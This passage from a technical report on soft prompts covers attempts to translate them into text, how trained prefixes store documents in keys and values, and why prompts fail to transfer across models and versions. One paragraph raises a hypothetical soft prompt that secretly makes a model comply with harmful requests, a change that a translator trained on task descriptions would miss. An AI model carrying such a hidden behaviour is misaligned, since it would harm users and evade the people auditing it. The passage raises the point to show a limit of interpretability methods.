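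The translated descriptions averaged 0.22 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the wording of the reference answers. The soft prompts averaged about 0.7, so the descriptions kept about 32% of the soft prompts' performance. InSPEcT, an earlier method that gets the model to describe a soft prompt without training a translator, kept 13%. About 84% of the translated descriptions did at least as well as a generic request for the best prediction.

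The 32% doesn't measure how much of the prompt's meaning the translator recovered. On the training tasks, even the original human-written instructions scored only about 0.24, so a perfect translation might not have done much better. Most of the soft prompt's advantage must come from something the instructions leave out. Part of it may be the exact form of the answers, because ROUGE-L gives a correct answer a lower score when it has extra words around it. A single description per task averaged 0.18, so choosing the best of ten also raised the translator's score.

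Some of the translations were wrong. One soft prompt made the model rate film reviews on a five-point scale, but its translation was an instruction to sort sentences into invitations, requests for retweets and other information. The translation was fluent, so someone who didn't know the task could not have spotted the mistake.

A correct translation still leaves a lot unexplained. Kongsomjit and colleagues point out that their translator learned to describe what the task is, not how the model solves it. This is because the descriptions in its training data came from the tasks, not from any analysis of the prompts. Suppose two soft prompts were trained on the same trivia questions, but one also makes the model comply with harmful requests. Both would have the same target description, so the translator would learn to ignore the difference. Likewise, it might translate a factuality prompt as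 "answer truthfully" even if the prompt worked mainly by making the model favour short answers.

Another approach is to have the model itself describe the soft prompt. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, asking the model directly what the vectors meant usually yielded only the nearest token, a space. So the researchers had the model describe training images with the soft prompt attached, then summarised the descriptions into a written prompt. This prompt scored 12.5 on object detection, as high as the best text search. But a prompt written by the same procedure without the soft prompt scored 12.2, so the vectors added almost nothing. A useful description is therefore weak evidence of what a soft prompt does unless researchers also run the procedure without the soft prompt.

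### Keys and values in trained prefixes

*Learned Structure in CARTRIDGES* (Diaz, 2025) examines how long prefixes that store documents work inside the model. During training, the prefixes' values often changed direction about ten times as much as their keys. The keys affect how much attention each position receives, and the values determine what that position adds to the output.

Diaz then took prefixes that stored medical records and replaced their keys with keys from prefixes trained on other documents. The table shows how many of 200 multiple-choice questions about the records each model answered correctly. Guessing would get about 40 right. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows how many questions both versions would get right if each version's success on a question were independent of the other's.

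| Model | Original keys | Swapped keys | Right with both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 68 | 34 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 | 57 | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3 4B | 71 | 57 | 40 | 20 |

The models kept most of their performance, which suggests that a prefix stores most of what it learns about a document in its values. The keys act more like a routing system that works for several documents.

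However, both prefixes in each swap started from the same text, a Wikipedia article on gradients, and training was fairly short, so their keys were probably still similar. The experiment therefore doesn't show that any set of keys would work. Diaz suggests that randomly initialized prefixes do badly because training has to find good keys as well as good values.

It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary soft prompts, whose keys and values can't change independently. Knowing that the values store the content also doesn't show what that content is.

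### Why vectors don't fit another model

A model's embedding space has no standard layout. Suppose an engineer reorders the 3,840 numbers in each of Gemma's embeddings and rearranges the weights to match. The model will still give the same output for any text, because the embedding table changes along with everything else. But a soft prompt trained earlier will stop working, because its numbers are still in the old order. Two separately trained models differ in much more than the order of their numbers, and their embeddings may have different lengths. Llama 3.1 8B's embeddings have 4,096 numbers, so Gemma's soft prompt can't be used with it at all.

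Moving a soft prompt to another task on the same model is easier than moving it to another model. *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 17 tasks. Soft prompts generally worked well on other tasks of the same type, such as a different set of reviews. On other types of task, they often did no better than random vectors.

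Su and colleagues trained small networks to convert soft prompts for RoBERTa-large (330 million parameters) into soft prompts for T5 (11 billion parameters). They trained one converter on laptop reviews and another on MNLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another. The table shows T5's accuracy on tasks that neither converter was trained on.

| Task | T5's own prompt | Random vectors | Converter trained on laptop reviews | Converter trained on MNLI |
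|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 97.4 | 49.0 | 89.3 | 48.8 |
| Restaurant reviews | 88.1 | 17.0 | 85.7 | 17.0 |
| Does one statement follow from another? (SNLI) | 93.4 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 88.2 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 95.2 | 49.3 | 50.7 | 82.7 |

Each converter worked on tasks similar to its training task but was useless on others. Working on similar tasks required training the converter on T5's performance on a task. When Su and colleagues instead trained a converter to produce vectors close to T5's own prompt, it worked only on its training task.

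This fits the finding that nearby vectors can do different things. Su and colleagues also compared prompts by which of the model's neurons (its internal units) they activated. Similarity in activated neurons predicted transfer between tasks slightly better than similarity of the vectors did, with rank correlations of 0.50 and 0.45 on RoBERTa-large. According to *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022), counting only the neurons most relevant to the target task raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.71 on its set of tasks.

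### Moving a prompt to a new version

A soft prompt may also fail to carry over to an updated version of the same model, even though the old and new versions are often closely related. Lester, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Retraining by Recycling Parameter-Efficient Prompts*, had little success moving soft prompts even between copies of T5 Base that differed only in the random seed for their training. They compared the embeddings of 4,000 common tokens in two models, worked out a conversion from one set to the other, and applied it to the soft prompt.

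On film reviews, the converted prompts averaged 64.7% accuracy on T5 Base, compared with 59.2% without a prompt and 92.3% for prompts trained on the new model. On T5 Large, they averaged 69.6%, below the 75.0% without a prompt. In the best settings, 88.9% of converted prompts beat using no prompt, but they fell far short of prompts trained on the new model. Prompts that had trained for longer were also harder to convert, apparently because they were more closely fitted to the original model.

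These figures come from a lenient test that only compared the probabilities of the valid labels. When the model had to write its own answer, the converted prompts scored zero because the output matched none of the labels. Converted prompts for factuality and abstention may well fail too, since they have to work on freely written answers.

In a newer test, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* moved its object-detection prompts from Qwen3-VL-8B to the later Qwen3.5-9B without any conversion, with mixed results. The average score rose from 9.9 without a prompt to 10.7, but the same prompts had reached 14.7 on the original model. The transferred prompts raised scores on 13 datasets, by an average of 2.9 points, and lowered them on the other 7, by an average of 3.1. The vectors still transferred better than written descriptions derived from them, which did worse on 18 of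 the 20 datasets.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs*, transfer a soft prompt from a small model to a large one. The large model's provider first trains the small model to imitate the large one. A customer then trains a soft prompt on the small model with private data. The provider then trains a matching prompt for the large model on public text, using KL divergence to make it affect the large model much as the customer's prompt affects the small one. They report that the resulting prompts work well. But the method still requires training on the large model, so its main advantage is that the customer's data stays private.

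### After a model update

An operator who updates a model should therefore assume that its reliability prompt no longer works until tests show otherwise. The operator should first compare the new model with and without the old prompt, because the prompt may now add errors, and the new model may make fewer of the mistakes it was meant to prevent. The operator should also repeat tests of other abilities and safeguards, and set a new confidence threshold for a checking prompt like ASPIRE's.

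If the old prompt fails, the operator has to retrain it, which requires the original training data and the loss code as well as the file of vectors. Su and colleagues found that starting from a converted prompt often reached the usual performance much sooner on tasks similar to the converter's training task, in one case after a thirtieth of the training. But the best settings may differ on the new model, as Siddiqui and colleagues found with Gemma and Llama.

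LoRA matrices are also tied to the model they were trained on, so switching to LoRA would not avoid this work. When another company hosts the model, that company may also update it without notice. A soft prompt is safest on a fixed version of the model that stays available until its replacement has passed the same tests.
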